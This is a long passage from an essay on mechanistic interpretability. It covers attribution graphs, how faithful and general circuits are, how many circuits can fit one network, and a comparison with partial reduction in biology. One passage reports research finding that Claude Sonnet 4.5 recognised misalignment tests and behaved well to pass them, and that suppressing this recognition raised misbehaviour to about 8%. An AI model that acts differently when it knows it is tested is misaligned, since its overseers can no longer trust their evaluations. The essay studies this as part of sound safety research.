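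To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to the replacement model to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is good. To judge the explanation, we need to know how much of the output depends on the error terms.

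The resulting attribution graph maps how the words of one prompt lead to one output through the active features. For example, the researchers gave the 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leads to features for producing its first letter, and those features lead to a feature for "DAG".

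Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much these errors limit the tracing. The completeness score (unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test) is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt. In one representative graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

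The replacement score is lower because the errors compound. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, we can trace only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence after two steps.

People cannot read a full graph, which may have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. In one example, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. The published diagrams are even simpler, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much they explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem.

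### What the graphs miss

Sometimes a graph contains too many errors to trace what caused a behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware with its letters scrambled, the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

The fixed attention weights are a more general problem. Because of them, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for the option labelled B, but did not show how the model had identified that option as the right one. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

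The two kinds of circuit therefore have nearly opposite gaps. Wang and colleagues explained why heads attend to one name rather than another, but left the MLPs unexplained. Attribution graphs break down the work of the MLPs but take the attention weights as given. The 87% for the first and the 0.80 for the second are not comparable, because they measure different things over different parts of a model.

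A graph could also describe the replacement model correctly and still be wrong about the original, since the two models may reach the same output in different ways. To test this, the researchers altered features in the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. When they ablated one feature, the graph's estimate of its influence on other features correlated with the real effect at 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the replacement model as a whole, the predicted effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate after many layers.

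Other groups have since taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making the graphs, which it said "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

An incomplete graph can still be useful. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes a program that uses the structure of attribution graphs to detect mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning. The structure predicted mistakes well, but the patterns that indicated a mistake differed from one kind of reasoning to another.

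Researchers have not settled on a standard for judging circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes a common framework for evaluating the field's claims. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that several circuits in a very small network can each reproduce the network's behaviour without error, so even a perfect score may not identify a single circuit.

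Each of these figures covers one task or one prompt, and we cannot add them up to get the share of a model's whole behaviour that researchers have explained. Researchers cannot solve this simply by choosing a broader task, because if the task is to predict the next token in any text, a search for the components that matter may return the entire model (Sun and Toneva, 2026, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*).

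## Does a circuit hold beyond the inputs it was found on?

Researchers usually look for a circuit using prompts built from a template, a sentence with blanks for a few words. The standard dataset for indirect objects comes from 15 templates like "When [A] and [B] left the [place], [B] gave the [object] to", and a program fills the blanks at random.

Templates make the experiments much easier to interpret. A researcher who wrote the template knows the right answer to every prompt. For resample ablation, she can take the replacement activity from a prompt that uses the same template with different names. The two prompts then line up word for word and differ only in the names, so she can attribute any change in the output to the names.

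Because the researcher keeps everything else about the sentence fixed, she does not find out whether the model uses the same heads when the sentence is passive, or when a paragraph separates the names. The circuit may hold only for her sentence frames, much as a finding about one strain of worm may hold only for that strain.

### Share recovered and share covered

A high faithfulness score does not help with this, because it comes from the same kind of prompt as the circuit. An invented example shows why. Suppose that people send a model a million prompts, and that 200 of them call for an indirect object. On those 200, the right name leads by 3.5 on average in the full model, by 3.15 in the circuit and by 0 when everything is ablated. The share of the effect that the circuit recovers is

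F = (3.15 − 0) / (3.5 − 0) = 0.9

and the share of all inputs that the task covers is

c = 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Now suppose that 200,000 of the million prompts call for an indirect object, and that the average leads are the same as before. F is still 0.9, but c is 20%. The calculation of F uses only the prompts that call for an indirect object, so we cannot learn from F how many other prompts there are. A perfect circuit would raise F to 1 but leave c at 20%.

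F measures how far one name leads another, and most of the other prompts contain no such pair of names, so we cannot multiply F by c and conclude that the circuit explains 0.018% of the model's behaviour. The same heads may do something useful on those prompts or nothing at all. We also cannot estimate c from the studies of indirect objects, because their prompts come from a generator rather than from a sample of what people write.

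### Changing the sentence

As Wang and colleagues described the circuit in GPT-2 small, it detects which name occurs twice and steers the model away from it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts in which both names occur twice, such as "When Mary and John left the house, Mary was cheerful. John gave the keys to". The description gives no reason to prefer "Mary" here. In other prompts "Mary" occurred three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind:

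| Occurrences of the right name | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model performed worse on the new prompts, but the circuit did not. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The published circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit avoids "John" every time. The original prompts could not reveal this because they repeat only "John".

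They then looked for circuits that fit the new prompts. All 26 heads reappeared. The circuit needed only 10 connections beyond the original 110 when "Mary" occurred twice, and 20 when it occurred three times. These additions brought F to 0.77 and 0.79. So the parts carried over well, but the description of what they do together needs revising. It is also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order matters, since both the model and the new circuit did better when the right name came first.

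Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a broader test with three models and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, remembering which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote several versions of each task, found a circuit for each version, and tested each circuit on another version. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful on the new version as the circuit found on that version.

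| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The many one-way results may occur because the circuit for a harder version of a task includes everything the easier version needs. Some of the failures may be slight, since any shortfall larger than the noise counted as a failure, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

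Using more varied prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. Most methods average each connection's importance over all the prompts and return a single circuit, even if the model handles some of the prompts differently. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition with the box task in Llama-3.1. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to do the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its connections belonged to one of the two separate circuits but not both. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task would have found a faithful circuit without being able to tell that it contained two mechanisms.

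Small changes in wording can affect a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence frames trigger different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on the indirect-object task and two others. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), one of the name mover heads receives completely different signals when the two names swap places, although its role stays the same. By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that, on average, 73% of a task's key heads are the same whether the prompt gives an instruction or a few examples.

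These results are compatible because the 73% figure refers to heads, while the other two studies examined connections and signals. Nainani and colleagues likewise found the same heads with extra connections. The more finely researchers describe a circuit, the less of it seems to carry over to new prompts.

### Looking for the worst prompts

An average can also hide failures within the template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activity, giving a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's next-word probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two are identical.

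| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The circuit that handles years held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The indirect-object circuit's worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Their test used ordinary sentences, but it was harsher than the usual one because the replacement prompt could have a different object and place as well as different names.

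They also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. If a researcher draws 1,282 prompts at random and finds the divergence that 96% of them stay within, there is a 95% chance that at least 95% of all such prompts stay within it too. This guarantee is useful and takes little work to get, but it applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, not to prompts with another sentence frame.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked instead at the prompts that the model gets wrong. Out of 100,000 indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because the model errs so rarely, the circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8% of all the prompts. A rule that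 always picked the right name would explain nothing about the model, yet it would agree with the model on 99.1% of them.

Zhang and colleagues added heads at 63 positions and tested the larger circuit on new prompts. It reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind did much worse.

The object in the sentence caused many of these errors. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and 107 of those disappeared when the researchers gave the added heads information about a "snack" instead of the original object. Nobody knows which property of the object matters, but this result supports the earlier suspicion about kisses and necklaces. The three-step description of the circuit does not mention the object.

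### Other tasks and other models

If a circuit explains a particular task, removing it should damage that task more than removing another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs failed the test, because ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. These circuits shared most of their components, even when the tasks were unrelated. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within each task.

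Transfer can therefore be a bad sign as well as a good one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked out 12 neurons that mattered when Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and by nearly as much on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so they probably carried no information about the particular country.

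Circuits also differ between models that do the same task equally well. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares the attention heads that matter most for identifying indirect objects. These are the name movers in GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B, and heads that attend to the previous word in Pythia 1B. The paper recommends reusing the procedure for finding circuits on a new model, but not the circuit itself.

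### Eighty-five perfect circuits

The problems so far come from testing too few inputs, but Méloux and colleagues showed that several circuits may pass a test even when it covers every input. They trained a tiny network on XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. There are only four possible inputs (apart from a little random noise), and the network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit. For each one, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly.

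Next, Méloux and colleagues asked what each neuron in a perfect circuit might be computing. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7. Each reading then limits how we can read the neurons in the next layer. They counted only readings that stay consistent all the way to the output, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

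They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. An algorithm passed at a given place if changing one of its intermediate steps always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Both algorithms passed, at 159 places in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

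### Does it matter?

One reply is that a circuit need not hold beyond those inputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If we only want an explanation to predict and control a network, we can use whichever explanation is convenient, as long as the alternatives agree on the inputs we care about. But two circuits that match on one template may give different predictions for another sentence, and then we have to choose between them.

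Choosing the simplest circuit does not always settle which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images and so equally simple. It also argues that someone who believes a network really runs one algorithm still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Removing tests can only let more explanations pass, so the remedy is to add tests and report every explanation that passes them all. The same applies to prompts, and the sentences with two Marys were useful because they revealed a difference between the circuit and the model that the original sentences could not.

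Another reply is that the circuits only look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in networks that used two separate rules, but they could have missed differences at particular word positions or inside a component.

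In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes this reply for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict. The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and circuits of such different sizes cannot overlap much. But even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the computation happens mainly in the early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

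Both may be right, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the words, while Mahale mostly varied the method. The circuits found with one method may well be versions of one mechanism, even if different methods find different things.

Yavuz also found direct evidence in ordinary language models that two separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as who the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King* is. The main character is Simba, and his enemy is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only for the first step, in this example the main character. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, here from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed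 the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Changing an answer is easier than reproducing one, so these subsets are not rival explanations of the whole behaviour.

### When do two networks share an interpretation?

If many circuits fit each network, it may be more useful to look for what different networks share. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for small sets of directions in a model's internal numbers that carry the information a task needs. In the indirect-object task, six models from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 each had such a core at the repeated name and at the end of the sentence. On new sentence frames with new names, the models still chose correctly when Schiffman kept only the core at those two places, and did little better than chance without it. This test is stronger than most circuits have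 faced, although the sentences were of the same general kind. The result does not identify which heads build the core.

Sun and Toneva developed a way to judge whether two networks share an interpretation without working out what that interpretation is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To test for this, they make variants of each network by altering components that its circuit does not need, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They measure how often two variants of the same network have more similar internal activity than one variant from each network. If the networks share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time.

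Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side. If variants of the same network are closer in s of the comparisons over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The congruity is 1 if variants of the same network are closer in 10 of them, and 0 if they are closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflects how closely two procedures are related.

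They then turned to indirect objects, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But making the variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in the circuit could affect the score. The comparison for indirect objects also used only 200 sentences.

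## Is a partial circuit the same kind of success as a partial reduction?

Wang and colleagues used a diagram of interacting parts to explain one thing that GPT-2 small does on one family of sentences. De Bono and his coworkers had done much the same for worms, and Schaffner presented their diagram as a typical partial reduction. Philosophers have compared interpretability with neuroscience and with the search for mechanisms in biology, but none seems to have applied Schaffner's account to neural networks, so critics have not yet had a chance to respond to the comparison below.

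### The circuit by Schaffner's standards

Schaffner required a partial reduction to appeal to parts, to explain some larger-scale outcome, and to include statements that connect the two. Here the parts are attention heads, and the outcome is the whole network's preference for "Mary" over "John". Most of the connecting statements are causal, such as the claim that S-inhibition heads make the name movers give less weight to "John". One instead identifies the preference with a difference between two logits. This identity is about as unimpressive as "social feeding is clumping", because the researchers chose to measure the preference that way.

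| | Worm model (2002) | Indirect-object circuit (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Why worms without NPR-1 clump | Why GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs once |
| Parts | A channel, two types of neuron, one unidentified neuron | 26 attention heads in seven groups |
| Idealisation | Describes graded effects only in words | Holds all other heads at their average output |
| Main gaps | The substance from the bacteria, and neuron XXX | The MLPs, and routes outside the circuit |
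| Tested on | Laboratory mutants on a bacterial lawn | Sentences from 15 templates |

Both explanations mix vocabularies, but in different ways. The worm model refers to proteins, neurons and groups of worms, which are parts and wholes of one another. The circuit refers to heads and names, which are not related as part and whole. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use the standard philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, which is the internal component or pattern of activity, and its content, which is what it stands for. "Name mover" describes a vehicle by its content. The worm model does this only to a small extent, in the claim that ASH detects something noxious. The circuit is therefore interlevel in a looser sense than Schaffner meant.

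More seriously, both explanations have labels that suggest they cover more than they do. Schaffner wrote that the worm model explains social as opposed to solitary feeding, but it covers only worms without NPR-1. "Indirect object identification" likewise sounds like a general ability, but the circuit covers only one model and a few sentence frames. Even there, it misdescribes what the model does when both names occur twice. Schaffner's definition of dominance had the same fault, since it fitted only one pair of alleles.

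In *Reducing the Dauer Larva*, Arciszewski argues that a molecular model need only cover the causal factors that biologists have demonstrated, and only under reproducible experimental conditions. By that standard, the circuit is a good result despite its narrow scope, provided the researchers treat the templates as part of their claim.

Schaffner's account fits circuit analysis less well when it comes to field elements, the accepted explanations and background knowledge that a research article draws on. Worm biologists agree on a list of 302 neurons, but interpretability researchers disagree about whether the parts of a network are heads, neurons, features or something else. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers who extract features from the same model find a few broad ones or many narrow ones depending on the settings they use, and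 they have no principled way to choose. Researchers who propose rival circuits can therefore disagree about what the parts are as well as what they do. Schaffner set such disputes aside by limiting his account to explanations that use a field's accepted theories.

### Nothing left to measure

The worm is about as easy to study as an animal can be. Eronen and Bringmann point out that it was the first organism to have both its genome and its nervous system completely mapped. Even so, in 2002 nobody knew which cell XXX was.

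A network has no XXX in that sense. Anyone with a copy can list every component and read its exact value on any input. When Wang and colleagues left the MLPs unexplained, they had all the numbers but lacked a description of what the numbers do.

A computer that runs GPT-2 small on a prompt calculates the output from the weights, which amounts to deriving the behaviour from the smallest parts. Wimsatt distrusted claims that such derivations are possible in principle, but people perform them on neural networks all the time. These derivations also rule out strong emergence, in Schaffner's sense, for anything the network outputs. Yet nobody thinks that running the model explains why it predicts "Mary". Kitcher had said that a molecular derivation of Mendel's laws might explain nothing, and running a network is close to a real example of such a case.

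Nagel wanted to derive laws, whereas running the model gives one output for one prompt. This is closer to the case-by-case reduction that Kimbrough proposed for genetics. To derive the generalisation that GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs once, a researcher would have to show that it holds for every sentence of some kind, and no finite number of runs could show this because the variety of sentences is unlimited. A circuit is an attempt to explain why the generalisation holds. Schaffner's decision in 2006 to keep the connecting statements and drop derivability therefore looks right for networks too.

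Researchers can also build a part from their own description of it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, discusses a 2021 project at OpenAI on a circuit that detects curves in images. Nick Cammarata and his colleagues tried to write down the circuit's algorithm and implement it from scratch in a new network. This is a more demanding test than ablation because a part that researchers build themselves contains only what they put there. When they ablate everything outside an existing circuit, the circuit still contains whatever they have failed to understand about it. Biologists cannot yet make an ASH neuron from a description and install it in a worm.

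### How large the gap is

De Bono and his coworkers could not say what percentage of social feeding their model explained. A faithfulness score seems to provide such a percentage for a circuit, and the error nodes in an attribution graph also show where the explanation is incomplete.

Geneticists also report percentages, such as the share of the variation among worms that two genes account for, so the contrast with biology is smaller than it seems. That share depends on which strains the biologists crossed, much as a faithfulness score depends on the prompts and the ablation method. Interpretability researchers have the advantage that they can change one of these choices, keep everything else exactly the same, and see how much the score changes.

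### Claims that something never happens

A biologist who asks why worms gather has learned something if she finds one mechanism, even if there are others. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI systems safe, and some of them would like to establish that a model will never do a certain thing, such as deceive its users. That is a claim about every input:

for every prompt x, the model does not do B on x

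A circuit supports a different kind of claim, that certain components are enough to produce B on a certain type of prompt. Researchers could collect many such circuits without learning whether the model has another way to produce B. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup name movers, so someone who tried to stop it from naming the indirect object by disabling the usual name movers would have failed almost completely.

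Testing a model on more prompts does not rule out misbehavior. If it behaves well on all of 3,000 prompts drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts from the same source. It could still fail on nearly 1,000 prompts in a million, and the estimate does not apply to prompts from other sources. Understanding the mechanism is attractive because that understanding might apply to inputs nobody has tried.

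Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that the field will ever be able to give robust guarantees. "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to do that, he said in a 2025 interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises a more modest hope, that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if other techniques filled the gaps. That would be useful for noticing behaviour that a model shows often, but much less useful for ruling out something it does once in a million conversations.

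### Full reverse engineering

Barez and colleagues count six research orientations in the field, including an ambitious one that aims at complete understanding and a pragmatic one that aims at useful interventions. Gurnee and colleagues stated the ambitious view early, when they wrote in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that researchers can fully interpret and even reverse-engineer neural networks.

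They argued from biology. Natural selection had no reason to make organisms intelligible, but the same patterns recur in many organisms because they have to work with limited energy and space and a common set of materials. Networks also work under constraints, such as a fixed number of parameters, so they should have recurring patterns too. Cells and genes once seemed hopelessly complicated, but scientists did not declare them uninterpretable.

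The analogy with biology is a good reason to keep trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, but it does not show that we can do so "fully". If Schaffner is right, biologists made their progress through partial explanations, and the sweeping reduction he once expected never arrived. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe biology's achievement as understanding core principles well enough to intervene in living systems and control them, which is much less than reverse-engineering an organism. They can rightly reply that experiments on networks are much quicker and more precise, but this helps only to the extent that a lack of experiments held biologists back.

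A more recent approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. Superposition is one suspected reason why ordinary networks are hard to interpret. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing several. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to serve unrelated functions.

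The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark comes next.

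A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. If the model works this way, it should close a nested list with only one bracket when the list is long enough, because the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake, and that dense models of similar ability made it too. They also caused the sparse model to make errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

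This explanation did better than most circuits found in ordinary models, because it correctly predicted behaviour on inputs unlike the ones it came from. It also shows that a partial explanation can contribute to safety by revealing a failure that nobody had thought to test for, although it cannot rule out other failures.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and examined each by hand for about a day, but they could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways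 that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A further worry is that researchers have made sparse models easier to study, as they did with the N2 worm, whose solitary feeding is almost unknown in the wild. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own explanation, far more than in dense models, so the two kinds of model differ in interpretability, which is what matters here.

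The bracket mistake is some evidence that they nevertheless work alike. Gao and colleagues looked for more evidence by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

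### Partial understanding put to use

Nanda was one of Gurnee's co-authors in 2023. By December 2025 his team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal, a change that resembles Schaffner's. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that progress towards the ambitious goal had been disappointing and that the field's real successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". The remaining obstacles it listed included superposition, persistent errors in methods that extract features, and networks' tendency to compensate for whatever researchers ablate.

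In the post's main example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They could do this without knowing how the model recognised tests. According to the post, however, it is hard in such work to be sure that a change in behaviour is not just a side effect of the intervention.

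Schaffner would probably not have called this a partial reduction, because it lacks a causal model of how the behaviour arises. It is closer to what Bickle asks for, since the researchers intervened inside the system and tracked what it did. The pragmatic programme therefore gives up more than Schaffner did. He gave up sweeping reductions but still wanted explanations, whereas Google DeepMind treats explanation as one means among several and recommends trying the simplest method first.

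The team thinks ambitious work can continue, but wants researchers to judge it by whether it helps with specific tasks. It learned this from its research on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of features. For much of 2024 the team measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the activity, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from a practical test. It had expected detectors built from these features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. The task can also be about understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists would pass this kind of test.

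In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The history of the operon gives some support to both views. Jacob and Monod set out to solve a puzzle about one bacterial enzyme and ended up with a theory of how genes are controlled, but they got there through small experiments with clear results.

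### The case against the mechanistic aim

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should expect little from mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour depends on many weak interactions. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain decisions neuron by neuron.

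They also argue that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind may be no longer than a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. The explanation will omit the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones.

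The argument from size is a convincing reason to doubt that a whole model has a short explanation, but it does not apply to a single behaviour, which may well have a simple one. The point about unusual cases does apply to single behaviours, since the published circuit for GPT-2 small missed most of the model's errors. But Zhang and colleagues recovered most of them by adding heads, which suggests that some exceptions have causes that can be found.

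Hendrycks and Hiscott add that more than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting use. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The bracket circuit, which appeared six months after the essay, is a counterexample, though in a tiny model. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control a model, without working out the underlying mechanism. Anthropic's researchers did something very close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that work is not a counterexample.

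The essay calls the mechanistic approach "reductionist". Williams and colleagues reject that label because, as mechanists in biology argue, the lowest level need not be the most important. Their reply works better against the label than against the essay's argument, because a model might be too complicated for useful mechanistic explanations at any level.

### Incomplete mechanisms

Most philosophers who write about interpretability start from the account of mechanisms that Machamer, Darden and Craver gave in 2000. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, for example, recommend intervening inside a network over studying only its behaviour.

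Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies stop too early, when researchers have found a component that affects a behaviour and call it a mechanism without saying what it does or how it works with others. Such results can give a false sense of understanding. For instance, researchers found that knowing where a language model stores a fact does not reliably tell you where to edit it. Earlier work had located parts of a model that carry factual information, and it had seemed natural that altering those parts would be the best way to change a fact.

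The indirect-object circuit does well by this standard, and Vilas and colleagues cite it as a good example, because it describes a sequence of steps and assigns each to particular heads. The worm model meets the standard only in part. It gives ASH and ADL a role, but XXX is little more than a name for whatever suppresses clumping. Schaffner could accept that gap because the diagram marks it openly. The gaps that Vilas and colleagues object to are harder to notice, since a diagram with every component labeled can look complete even if nobody knows what some of the components do.

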